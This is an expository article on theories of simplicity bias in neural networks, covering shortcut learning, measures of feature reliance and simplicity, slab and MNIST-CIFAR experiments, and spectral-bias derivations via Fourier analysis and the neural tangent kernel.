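# Theoretical explanations of simplicity bias in neural networks

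## When several rules fit the training data equally well

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained neural networks to implement simple functions even when more complex ones fit the training data equally well. It matters because training data rarely determine a single rule. Often several rules give the right label to every training example but different labels to some other inputs, and a network that fits the data perfectly implements one of them. Theories of simplicity bias are attempts to explain which rule the network learns and why.

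Suppose every training image of class 1 shows a red circle and every training image of class 2 shows a blue square. A *feature* is a property of the input that helps predict the label, such as colour or shape. Colour and shape are each a *label-perfect feature* here, because either one alone predicts every training label correctly. A blue circle is a *conflict input*, which is an input for which two label-perfect features predict different labels. Its colour predicts class 2 and its shape predicts class 1, so the trained network's answer shows which of the two features the network uses.

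Testing a network on one blue circle is not enough to identify the rule it has learned. Two colours and two shapes make four kinds of image, and the training data fix the answer for only two of them. That leaves four possible functions: go by colour, go by shape, answer class 1 only if the image is both red and a circle, or answer class 1 if it is either. A network that puts the blue circle in class 2 could be using the colour rule or the rule that requires both properties. A red square distinguishes them, because the colour rule puts it in class 1 and the other rule puts it in class 2.

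Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, call this situation underspecification and point out that the training set cannot determine which rule is correct. The correct rule depends on what someone later wants the network to do. A theory of simplicity bias should instead predict what the network will do, whether or not anyone wants it to.

### Weights and functions

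A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers (for the first layer of an image classifier, the brightness of each pixel), forms weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer produces a score for each class. The multipliers in the weighted sums are the network's *weights*. A large network has millions or billions of them, and they start at random values.

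Training adjusts the weights to lower a *loss*, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), takes a small random batch of examples, works out which direction to move each weight to lower the loss on that batch, moves all the weights a small step in those directions, and repeats. No step refers explicitly to colour or shape, and either rule classifies every training example correctly.

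In *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) use the term *parameter-function map* for the mapping from each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes. Many settings give the same function. In a ReLU network, for instance, doubling all the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out of it leaves every output unchanged. SGD moves through the space of weights, but whether the network classifies by colour or by shape is a property of the function it computes.

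A very large number of functions usually fit the training data. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) study networks with seven yes/no inputs, which have only 128 possible combinations. Training on 64 of these leaves about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> functions that fit the training data and differ on the other 64 combinations. A learner that chose among these functions at random would do no better than guessing on the combinations it hadn't seen. Trained networks do much better than that on simple targets, so they must be more likely to learn some of the fitting functions than others.

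### Why ordinary test accuracy cannot separate the rules

The standard check on a trained network is to hold back a random part of the data and measure accuracy on it. In the example, the held-back images are again red circles and blue squares, and both rules score 100%. More generally, take two rules $f$ and $g$. Their test errors can differ by at most

$$\Pr\big(f(x) \neq g(x)\big),$$

the probability that a randomly drawn test image is one on which they disagree. With no conflict inputs in the data, that probability is zero. Even if one image in a thousand were a conflict input, the two rules would differ by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

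*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a three-layer network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which were smaller, appeared in the other two corners. The network could therefore have classified the images by shape, location or number of white pixels. It did well on new images of the same kind, but did no better than random guessing when the researchers moved the objects elsewhere, because it had learned location.

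A theory can therefore explain why networks are accurate on ordinary test data without explaining why a network relies on colour rather than shape, or the reverse. Much of the literature is about accuracy. Mingard and colleagues, for example, set out to explain why networks with far more weights than data points generalise at all, and a network counts as generalising well whether it relies on colour or shape.

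### Measuring reliance

*Reliance* is how far a network's output depends on a given feature. Researchers measure it in two main ways.

One is to test on every combination of features, conflict inputs included. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, label the full set of combinations once by colour and once by shape, and compute the network's accuracy under each labelling. They prove that a network which scores 100% for one feature scores exactly $1/L$ for every other, where $L$ is the number of classes. With two classes, a pure colour network scores 100% for colour and 50% for shape. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, condense the comparison into a single score. If one codes the network's answer $\hat y$, the colour $c$ and the shape $s$ each as +1 or −1, and averages over a balanced set of probe images,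 it amounts to

$$\text{reliance on colour over shape} = \big|\,\overline{\hat y\, c}\,\big| - \big|\,\overline{\hat y\, s}\,\big|.$$

This gives +1 for a pure colour network, −1 for a pure shape network, and 0 for one that demands both red and round.

The other way is to shuffle one feature across the test inputs. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) replace that feature's value in each input with the value from another, randomly drawn input, and leave the other features unchanged. If accuracy drops to 50% on a balanced two-class problem, the network was depending entirely on the shuffled feature. If accuracy and scores stay the same, the network was ignoring it.

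Conflict inputs have a limitation when the features are less clean than in the toy case. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that they measure which feature dominates when two disagree, which may differ from how much ordinary recognition depends on each. The losing feature may still be present inside the network. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) also criticises the best-known conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, because the texture part also carries colour and fragments of outline. These concerns apply more to photographs than to red circles, but they are a reason to prefer results that hold under both kinds of measurement.

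### What "simple" can mean

The claim that networks prefer the simpler rule yields a prediction only once "simple" is defined. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, observe that there is still no broadly applicable measure of simplicity. They argue that simplicity should be a property of the function, since measures based on the weights can change when the function does not. Five measures recur in the theories.

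*Frequency.* Any function can be written as a sum of waves, some varying slowly across the input and some rapidly. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, evaluate a network on a regular grid of inputs, decompose the result into waves, and take the average frequency, weighting each frequency $k$ by the size $\tilde f(k)$ of its wave:

$$C_{\text{Fourier}}(f) = \frac{\sum_k \tilde f(k)\,k}{\sum_k \tilde f(k)}.$$

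A smooth function scores low. Images have too many dimensions for a grid, so *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) proposes a different frequency-based measure for them.

Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature. A feature is simplest when one straight cut separates the classes. If the classes alternate in five slabs along a line, the boundary needs four pieces.

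*Sensitivity* is how readily the output changes when the input changes slightly. For inputs made of yes/no values, one can count the single flips that would change the output and average that count over all inputs.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. No algorithm can compute it in general, so researchers use a compression measure instead. Valle Pérez and colleagues write a function's outputs on all inputs as a string of zeros and ones, then apply a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which relies on repeated patterns. This measure can miss structure. For example, a short program can generate a long pseudo-random string that a compressor can barely shorten.

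One can also call a feature simple if networks learn it quickly. Hermann and colleagues distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, which is how often it indicates the correct training label, from its *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. If two features both predict every training label correctly, their predictivity is equal, so a network's preference for one of them must come from availability.

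These measures can rank the same two rules in opposite orders. Take images of 100 black or white pixels. The first rule is a parity: pick 50 of the pixels, and answer yes if an odd number of them are black. The second is a weighted vote: give each of the 100 pixels its own arbitrary weight, let black count for and white against, and answer yes if the total is positive. (For yes/no inputs, the "waves" are themselves parities, and the frequency of each is the number of pixels it involves.)

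| Measure | Parity of 50 pixels | Weighted vote of 100 pixels | Simpler rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | a single wave involving 50 pixels | mostly waves involving one pixel | vote |
| Linear pieces | many (50 parallel cuts suffice) | one | vote |
| Sensitivity | 50 flips change the answer | about 8 on average, at most | vote |
| Kolmogorov complexity | about 100 bits to name the pixels, plus a short program | thousands of bits for most choices of weights | parity |
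| Ease of learning | very hard | easy | vote |

The entry on learning the parity rests on an old result reviewed in *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026). In the worst case, algorithms that learn only from averages over the data, as gradient descent roughly does, need exponentially many steps to find the hidden set of pixels. Every smaller group of pixels is uncorrelated with the answer, so finding part of the set doesn't improve predictions. A rule can therefore be short to state but nearly impossible to find through small improvements.

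Teney and colleagues find that frequency, polynomial order and compressibility are closely correlated on randomly drawn networks. Valle Pérez and colleagues also find that their measures correlate, though the measures differ in which regularities they capture. Paren expects the same of most functions outside carefully constructed cases. The choice of measure therefore matters little in everyday use, but the agreement makes theories harder to test. In the red-circle example, colour is probably simpler than shape on every measure in the table, because a network can read colour off a sum over pixels, while shape depends on how the pixels are arranged. Networks do usually go by colour in such experiments, but this result doesn't favour one measure over another because they probably all predict it. Experiments are more informative when they use cases constructed so that the measures disagree.

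### What a theory should be able to predict

A theory of feature choice should predict which feature a network will rely on, using only quantities available before training. It should also predict how that choice changes with the data, the architecture or the optimiser.

Availability has to be defined without reference to what the trained network learned, or the explanation becomes circular. If "available" just means "whatever the network ended up using", then the claim that networks use the most available feature is true by definition. Hermann and colleagues avoid this by setting availability when they generate the data. They multiply one feature's signal by a chosen factor before mixing it into the input. An intermediate approach is to train a separate network on each feature alone and see which feature takes fewer weights or less data to fit. Scimeca and colleagues estimate the complexity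 of colour and shape in roughly this way. This approach yields a testable prediction about the network trained on both features, but it doesn't explain why one feature was easier to fit.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a network uses whichever rule gives the shortest total description, counting the bits needed to state the rule and the bits needed to correct its mistakes on the labels. The number of bits needed for corrections grows with the number of examples, so with enough data the network should switch from a shorter rule to a longer, more accurate one. If both rules fit every label, there are no mistakes to correct, and the same reasoning implies that the network will use the shorter rule however much data one adds.

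Architecture also affects which rule a network learns. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken the location shortcut with the stars and moons, because it applies the same weights at every position in the image.

The optimiser is the hardest of the three to account for. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, analyse an idealised network with a separate part for each of two features. In their model, gradient descent on the whole dataset favours the easy but misleading feature, while SGD on small batches favours the correct one. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained a real image classifier using plain SGD at a low learning rate, varying only the scale of the random starting weights. Every scale gave more than 99.5% accuracy on the training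 data, but test accuracy ranged from 58.6% to 85.0%. With the optimiser Adam, the spread shrank to 4.3 points, and with a well-tuned SGD recipe it disappeared. They measured ordinary test accuracy, which isn't direct evidence about feature choice, but the results make it hard to believe that architecture and data alone determine which function the network learns.

Three competing accounts might meet the standard. According to the first, *spectral bias*, gradient descent fits the slowly varying parts of a target function before the rapidly varying ones, so a feature with a slowly varying rule reduces the loss early and leaves little error for another feature to correct. According to the second, the parameter-function map sends most settings of the weights to simple functions, so training is more likely to find a simple rule that fits than a complicated one. The third treats SGD as an approximate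 Bayesian sampler, which finds each function about as often as you would by drawing weights at random and keeping only the draws that fit the training data. If that were exactly right, the odds of colour against shape after training would equal the odds in a network with random weights, because the training data rule out neither.

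## What networks do when two features both predict every label

Under the sampling account, which feature a network uses is a matter of probability, and in the best-known experiments each feature's probability is close to zero or one. In 2020, Shah and colleagues built datasets with many features that each predicted every label but differed in simplicity, measured by how many linear pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. Standard networks relied only on the simplest feature. Later researchers have repeated this result, and some have found conditions under which it weakens.

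### One line against many slabs

Each input in the synthetic data has 50 features. In a *linear* feature, one class takes values between 0.1 and 1 and the other takes values between −1 and −0.1, so one cut at zero separates them. In a *k-slab* feature, the classes alternate across $k$ separate intervals, so separating them takes $k-1$ cuts. One dataset has one linear feature and forty-nine 5-slab features, and another has one 5-slab feature and forty-nine 7-slab features. A random rotation then mixes all the features into every number the network receives, so no single number isolates the simple feature.

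They also made an image version, MNIST-CIFAR, which joins a handwritten digit from MNIST to a small photograph from CIFAR-10. Zeros always come with cars and ones with trucks.

In their shuffling test, Shah and colleagues measured AUC as well as accuracy. AUC measures how well a network's scores rank one class above the other, with 1.0 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. They also compared the scores themselves, because a network could use the slabs only to adjust its confidence, without changing any answers.

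Shuffling the linear feature lowered the AUC to 0.5. Shuffling all 49 slab features at once left it at 1.0 and barely changed the network's scores. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way. They did the same when the simplest feature was a 5-slab and the others were 7-slabs, even though a 5-slab needs only two fewer cuts than a 7-slab (four rather than six). Even with 249 complex features and one simple one, a network with 2,000 hidden units had an AUC of 0.5 when the simple feature was shuffled and 1.0 when the complex ones were.

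The networks could learn the slabs. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature and kept the same number of training examples, the networks used the slabs and reached 100% accuracy.

It is tempting to think that training looks for the widest gap between the classes, but that would have led to a different rule. Consider a classifier that averages one rule for each of $d$ features. To flip its answer, a perturbation has to alter a good share of the features, so its length must grow roughly like $\sqrt{d}$. The trained networks were much easier to fool. Shah and colleagues looked for a single small perturbation that would upset a network's answers across the dataset, and 99.6% of it went into the linear feature. (They also prove, for a network with one hidden layer and a stripped-down version of the data, that training ends up relying on the linear feature.)

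On MNIST-CIFAR, four standard image classifiers relied entirely on the digit. The two features are slightly less evenly matched here than in the synthetic data, because a network that relied on the photograph would have made some mistakes on new images. GoogLeNet, one of the four, reached only 95.4% accuracy when trained to tell the cars from the trucks without the digits.

### When the simple feature is sometimes wrong

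Shah and colleagues then made the linear feature unreliable by drawing its value at random from the gap between the classes for 10% of the examples. A classifier using only this feature could get half of those right by luck and reach 95% accuracy overall. The other features were 7-slabs, each of which still allowed 100% accuracy. Fully connected networks with one or two hidden layers reached between 94.0% and 94.9% accuracy on test data, and shuffling the linear feature reduced their accuracy to chance. A search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not change this.

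Accuracy on the training data was higher, between 98.4% and 99.9%. The networks must have fitted most of the uninformative examples in a way that did not generalize to new data, even though they could have used the slabs, which would have generalized. This counts against the idea that a network learns the simplest feature first and then learns the next simplest to correct the remaining errors.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found a similar trade-off in a five-layer network. Its inputs were 32 yes/no values. Half carried an easy feature, which a single weighted sum can extract, and half carried a hard one, which requires an exclusive-or (yes if exactly one of two conditions holds). The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the network relied more on the easy feature even when the easy one matched only 80% of the time.

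They used only 256 training examples, however, and the amount of data affects which feature a network uses. Paren paired a parity feature over 8 bits, which matched the label 85% of the time, with a second parity feature whose size and predictivity varied. With 80,000 or more training examples, both fully connected networks and transformers came to use the more predictive feature in every combination. Marty and colleagues saw a similar switch from colour to digit shape when they enlarged a training set of coloured digits.

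More data does not always help a network use the more predictive feature. In another of Paren's experiments, five easy features each matched the label 60% of the time, and a sixth, harder feature always matched it. With 8,000 examples, both fully connected networks and transformers struggled to use the perfect feature once it covered 10 or more bits, unless the easy features were as small as possible. With unlimited fresh examples, the fully connected networks improved, but the transformers often did worse.

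Shah and colleagues' training set was large enough for the networks to learn the slabs on their own, but perhaps not large enough for the slabs to replace the noisy linear feature. Paren also trained with the optimiser Adam rather than SGD, so the two experiments differ in more than the amount of data. Either way, this limits the result only for imperfect features, because a feature that predicts every label makes no mistakes that extra data could reveal.

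### What an untrained network already separates

Counting linear pieces works for slabs but not for photographs. Image experiments by Hermann and Lampinen suggest another way to predict, before training, which feature a network will rely on. They generated pictures of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, and passed them through two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, whose weights were still random. Then they fitted a linear decoder, a single layer that predicts a feature from the network's activations. It decoded colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and from ResNet-50. Shape came second and texture third, though even texture was well above chance.

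Next they trained networks on data in which two of the three features each predicted every label. Colour was much easier to decode than shape after training on that pair, and shape was much easier to decode than texture after training on those two. Both architectures showed this order of decodability, which was also the order in the untrained networks. In some layers of AlexNet, the less decodable feature was harder to decode than it had been before training, even though it predicted every label.

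This measure of availability isn't circular, but the evidence for it comes from only two pairs of features in two architectures. Decodability also differs from reliance. In the experiment with yes/no inputs, where Hermann and Lampinen measured both, they could decode the easy feature fairly well even when it was useless for predicting the label, but they could decode the hard one reliably only when the network was using it.

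### Replications and exceptions

Zhang and colleagues replicated the MNIST-CIFAR result in 2026 with a small vision transformer, an architecture that Shah and colleagues had not tried. Its test accuracy was 99.85%. Shuffling the digits reduced accuracy to 48.05%, while shuffling the photographs left it at 99.85%. Adding a training penalty on complex functions did not change the results, as one would expect, since the network was already learning a simple function.

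*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) used conflict inputs instead of shuffling. Replacing each digit with one from the other class raised a four-layer network's error rate to nearly 100%, while replacing the photographs had no effect. The two ways of measuring reliance therefore agree in this case. Training with Muon, a recent optimiser that gives more weight to the less prominent directions in each update, did not lead the network to use the photographs either.

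Yunis found a way to make the network use the photographs. After each round of training, the method takes the three strongest directions in every weight matrix, then trains a new network from new weights and blocks it from using those directions. In the first round, the two strongest directions in the first layer looked like digit detectors. Over successive rounds, the error when the photographs were replaced rose from near zero to more than 60%, and ordinary test error rose too. The photographs had been learnable from the start, and the network began using them once it could no longer use the digits well.

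Even the early-round networks contained some information about the photographs. A linear decoder attached to the middle layers of five of them distinguished cars from trucks with 65.1% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for late-round networks. Yunis cautions that these figures are probably inflated because the decoder is large. *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (2025) reports that a guiding signal from the photographs also leads a network trained without labels to learn more complex features on MNIST-CIFAR.

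Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) report an exception that depends on the optimiser. In *The Rich and the Simple*, they replaced the slabs with overlapping Gaussian clusters and trained networks with one hidden layer. Gradient descent learned a straight boundary that used one feature, whereas Adam learned a bent boundary that used both. But the second feature improves accuracy in these data, so the result doesn't show what Adam does when each feature alone predicts every label. On MNIST-CIFAR, they report that Adam did better than SGD on the worst-performing group of images when they decoded the answer from the network's internal features. This is evidence about what the network represents, but its output could still depend only on the digit. Shah and colleagues had found extreme reliance on one feature with several optimisers.

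### How much depends on stylised data

In all the MNIST-CIFAR experiments, the two features sit in separate halves of the image, either one can change without affecting the other, and one is far easier than the other. In ordinary photographs, colour, texture and shape overlap, and any one of them rarely predicts every label. Shah and colleagues offered the extension to natural data as a conjecture.

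Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) used more natural data in *One-Pixel Shortcut*. For each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, they chose one pixel position and one colour, and set that pixel to that colour in every training image of the class. The rest of the image still identified the class, since a ResNet-18 trained on the original photographs classified the altered ones with 99.5% accuracy. Yet when they trained a ResNet-18 on the altered images, its accuracy on normal test photographs was 15.6%, compared with 94.0% after normal training and 10% for guessing. Compact vision transformers dropped to about 18%. A ResNet-18 that had already learned the clean photographs also came to rely on the shortcut when they fine-tuned it on the altered ones.

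The network may not have relied entirely on the pixel. When Wu and colleagues moved the pixel changes onto other images, the network's answer followed the pixel 72% of the time. That figure may underestimate its reliance, because the test, as they define it, transferred the change in brightness rather than the final colour, so the moved pixels differed somewhat from those in training.

The evidence is less clear when no shortcut has been planted. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, found that networks trained on two real image datasets depend on a low-dimensional projection of the input, a small number of weighted sums of the pixels. That is a kind of simplicity, but a few weighted sums can still combine several features. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) describes large vision models as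 learning a wide variety of features while favouring some over others. Networks probably rely entirely on one feature only when it is both very easy to learn and almost perfectly predictive, and most natural datasets probably don't contain such a feature.

The same contrast appears between networks trained from different random starting weights. On the stylised data, the starting weights seem to have no influence on which feature a network uses. Shah and colleagues combined independently trained networks into ensembles, and these remained insensitive to every complex feature. If some starting weights had led networks to use the slabs, the ensembles would probably have been sensitive to them. The networks' internal representations vary more. Hermann and Lampinen measured how similarly two separately trained networks represent the same set of images, and found a correlation of 0.62 for networks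 trained on shape but 0.41 for networks trained on texture, the harder feature.

On larger image-classification tasks, separate runs may also pick up different features. Yunis compared ten small networks with a single network four times as wide by fitting a linear decoder to their internal features on a related task. The decoder reached 29.8% accuracy with the ten networks' combined features and 25.1% with the wide network's. Part of that gain could come from the decoder having more numbers as input.

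### The regularities to explain

A theory of feature choice has to account for at least the following:

- Among label-perfect features of clearly different difficulty, networks rely on the easier one. Linear pieces predict the winner in the slab data, and decodability from an untrained network predicts which feature stays most decodable in the colour, shape and texture images.
- Reliance is total when the features are cleanly separate, even if the complex ones are far more numerous. It is strong but possibly incomplete for a planted pixel in a natural photograph. The losing feature can remain partly decodable from inside the network.
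- An easy feature can win even when it is less predictive than a hard one. With enough data the more predictive feature often takes over, but not in every architecture.
- The winner is the same from one random start to the next when the gap in difficulty is large. There is much less evidence about features that are nearly equal in difficulty, which is where an account based on odds would predict that different starts give different winners.

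## Why gradient descent learns low frequencies first

According to the spectral-bias account, networks prefer the easier feature because training first removes the parts of the error that vary slowly across inputs. Experiments support this order well, and two derivations explain it under stated conditions. It is less clear how much we can infer from this order about the rule a network ends up with.

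As the input $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the wave $\sin(2\pi kx)$ completes $k$ cycles, and $k$ is its *frequency*. When the input has more than one dimension, each wave also has a direction along which it rises and falls, and it stays constant at right angles to that direction.

In Shah and colleagues' slab data, the correct label switches once along the linear feature and four times along a 5-slab feature. Any sharp switch contains waves of every frequency, but the slab rule has more of its amplitude at high frequencies. If training fits low frequencies first, it should make progress on the linear rule first.

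### Experiments with sums of sine waves

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer ReLU network on 200 evenly spaced points from a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies 5, 10, 15, ..., 50. During training, they measured the amplitude of each frequency in the network's output and compared it with the target's. When all ten waves had the same amplitude, the network fitted them in order of frequency, lowest first.

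They then repeated the run with amplitudes that rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest, to test whether the network would fit a stronger fast wave before a weaker slow one. The fast waves now accounted for most of the error, so fitting them first would have lowered the loss most, but the network still fitted the slow waves first.

They also moved the weights of trained networks a small distance in random directions. The fast waves in the output deteriorated much sooner than the slow ones, which suggests that fast waves depend on finely tuned combinations of weights.

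In parallel, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, found that networks learn low frequencies first, and tested this on images. Fully decomposing a function of 784 pixels into waves is infeasible, so they used two substitutes. First, they looked only at waves along the direction in which the training images vary most. Second, they blurred the labels by averaging each image's label with those of similar images, and treated the blurred labels as the low-frequency part of the target and the remainder as the high-frequency part. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, and in networks as large as VGG16 (a standard image classifier), the relative error of the low-frequency part fell much faster.

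### How much each frequency pulls on the weights

The first derivation uses a network with one input, one hidden layer and the smooth activation function tanh, which rises gradually from −1 to 1:

$$f(x) = \sum_j a_j \tanh(w_j x + b_j).$$

*On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (Xu, Zhang and Cai, 2025) presents the argument in three steps.

1. Split the loss by frequency. The squared error summed over all inputs equals the squared error summed over all frequencies (Parseval's theorem). One can therefore write the loss as a sum of terms $L(k) = \tfrac12|\hat f(k) - \hat f^*(k)|^2$, where $\hat f(k)$ is the amplitude of frequency $k$ in the network's output and $\hat f^*(k)$ is its amplitude in the target.

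2. Find how much of each frequency a single unit contains. A tanh unit with a small weight $w_j$ is a gentle slope, and a gentle slope contains little fast variation. For small weights, its amplitude at frequency $k$ shrinks roughly as $e^{-\pi|k|/2|w_j|}$.

3. Differentiate. Changing one of the unit's parameters can affect frequency $k$ only as far as the unit contains that frequency, so the same factor appears in the gradient:

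$$\left|\frac{\partial L(k)}{\partial \theta}\right| \approx \big|\hat f(k) - \hat f^*(k)\big| \; e^{-\pi|k|/2|w_j|} \; F,$$

where $\theta$ is any of the unit's three parameters and $F$ collects factors that change more slowly with $k$.

With $w_j = 1$, the exponential is about 0.21 at frequency 1 and 0.0004 at frequency 5. If the remaining errors at the two frequencies are equal, the error at frequency 1 contributes roughly 500 times as much to the gradient. With $w_j = 0.5$, the ratio is nearly 300,000. The bias toward learning low frequencies first therefore depends on small weights and weakens as they grow.

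ReLU units have a corner, so they contain more high-frequency variation than tanh units. Rahaman and colleagues show that in a ReLU network with $d$ inputs, the amplitude at frequency $k$ falls as $k^{-(d+1)}$ in almost all directions, but only as $k^{-2}$ in directions perpendicular to the boundaries between the network's linear pieces. The influence of high frequencies therefore falls as a power of $k$ instead of exponentially. The network's steepest slope also limits the overall size of the amplitudes, and the size of the weights, which grow only gradually during training, limits that slope. In the sine-wave runs, the layers' weights grew as the network fitted higher frequencies.

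*Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks* (2019) extends this kind of argument to deep networks and to the initial, intermediate and final stages of training. In *A Unified Frequency Principle for Quantum and Classical Machine Learning*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a version for any sufficiently smooth model trained by gradient descent with very small steps. They prove that frequencies below a cutoff $\kappa$ account for at least a fraction $1 - \beta\kappa^{-m}$ of the decrease in the loss, where $m$ measures smoothness and $\beta$ is a constant. The bound is uninformative unless $\kappa^m$ exceeds $\beta$, so it does not determine which of two moderate frequencies the model learns first.

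In *General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes*, Wang and Gu (2026) point out another gap in these proofs. The proofs compare gradients, or changes in the loss, at a given moment, but they don't compare how long the error at each frequency takes to reach a given level.

### The neural tangent kernel

The second derivation does give learning times. It starts by asking how a training step on one input changes the output on another. Let $\nabla_\theta f(x)$ be the list of numbers saying how much the output on $x$ changes when each weight changes slightly. The *neural tangent kernel* (NTK) multiplies two such lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

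$$K(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

If the network's error on training input $x_i$ is $e_i$, gradient descent on the squared error moves the weights in the direction $-\sum_i e_i\,\nabla_\theta f(x_i)$. For small steps, the output on any input $x$ then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d f(x)}{dt} = -\eta \sum_i K(x, x_i)\, e_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A large $K(x,x_i)$ means that correcting the output on $x_i$ also moves the output on $x$ a long way.

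In general $K$ changes as the weights change. In very wide networks under suitable scaling, each weight moves so little that $K$ stays fixed, and the equation becomes linear. One can then split the errors on the training inputs into patterns, the eigenvectors of the matrix of values $K(x_i,x_j)$, which evolve independently. A pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$ keeps its form and shrinks as

$$\text{error}(t) = \text{error}(0)\; e^{-\eta\lambda t}.$$

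An example with two training inputs shows why smooth error patterns shrink faster. Suppose the inputs are close together, so that $K$ is 0.505 between each input and itself and 0.495 between the two. If the output is too high by the same amount on both, correcting either one also reduces the error on the other, and the eigenvalue is 0.505 + 0.495 = 1. If the output is too high on one and too low by the same amount on the other, the corrections nearly cancel, and the eigenvalue is 0.505 − 0.495 = 0.01.

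The shared error falls to 1% of its starting value when $\eta t$ reaches about 4.6. The opposed error is then still at $e^{-0.046}$, or about 95%, and takes 100 times as long to fall to 1%. An error is low-frequency if nearby inputs share it and high-frequency if it differs between them.

### How fast the eigenvalues fall

*The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (Basri, Jacobs and colleagues, 2019) calculates the eigenvalues for a wide ReLU network with one hidden layer. When the training inputs are spread evenly around a circle, the patterns are sine and cosine waves. The eigenvalues depend on whether the units have *bias terms*, constants that each unit adds to its weighted sum. The values below follow from the paper's formulas.

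| Frequency | Eigenvalue with bias | Learning time with bias, relative to frequency 1 | Eigenvalue without bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.226 | 1 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.056 | 4 | 0.113 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 20 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.0077 | 30 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.0041 | 56 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.0010 | 217 | 0.0021 |

With bias terms, the eigenvalues eventually fall as $1/k^2$, so doubling the frequency $k$ makes a wave take about four times as long to learn. Basri and colleagues checked this by training networks on single waves until the error reached 5% of its starting value. The training time grew as $k^{1.94}$ in networks with one and five hidden layers, and as $k^{2.11}$ in a ten-layer residual network, which has connections that skip layers. The theory assumes very wide, shallow networks, but its prediction roughly held for the deeper, narrower ones too. With a classification loss instead of the squared error,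 the exponent was 2.34.

The extra time needed to learn high frequencies grows with the input dimension. On the surface of an ordinary sphere, the predicted time to learn frequency $k$ grows roughly as $k^3$, and the measured exponents were between 2.7 and 3.2. The exponent rises roughly in step with the dimension. Computer arithmetic also puts a hard limit on the frequencies a network can resolve. *Why Shallow Networks Struggle to Approximate and Learn High Frequencies* (2023) concludes that for a two-layer ReLU network of any width, this limit is about $\varepsilon^{-1/(d+3)}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the precision threshold and $d$ the number of inputs. Leaving constants aside, a threshold of $10^{-8}$ allows frequencies up to about 100 with one input and only about 3 with thirteen.

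The last column of the table is an exception to the usual order. Without bias terms, every odd frequency from 3 upwards has eigenvalue zero, so the network cannot learn $\cos 3\theta$ but can learn the higher-frequency $\cos 4\theta$. Basri and colleagues fitted a bias-free network to 51 points on $\cos 3\theta$. The network matched every point using even frequencies, but deviated from the target between them. The eigenvalue determines the speed of learning, and frequency matters only because it usually determines the eigenvalue.

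### The frequency of a function and the frequency of an image

For image inputs, spectral bias concerns what Xu and colleagues call response frequency, which is how quickly the network's output changes as the pixel values change. Image researchers also use "frequency" for a different quantity, how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next. A blurred photograph has mostly low image frequencies, and a fine checkerboard has high ones.

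A rule for classifying images can have a low function frequency even if it depends on high image frequencies, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose one rule gives the pixels alternating positive and negative weights in a checkerboard pattern and answers yes if the weighted sum is positive. This rule depends on the finest detail in the image, but its function frequency is low because its answer switches only once as the sum increases. Suppose another rule divides average brightness into a hundred narrow bands and answers yes in every other band. This rule uses only the lowest image frequency, but its function frequency is high because its answer switches 99 times as brightness increases. Spectral bias predicts that a network will learn the checkerboard rule more easily, so a network that relies on fine texture does not contradict spectral bias.

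Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, measured the frequency of the functions that modern image classifiers learn. They added uncertainty to the CIFAR-10 training labels, varying the amount as a wave over the space of images. Networks learned low-frequency waves almost immediately but did not learn sufficiently high-frequency ones within 250 passes through the data. Wider networks learned a wave of a given frequency more readily.

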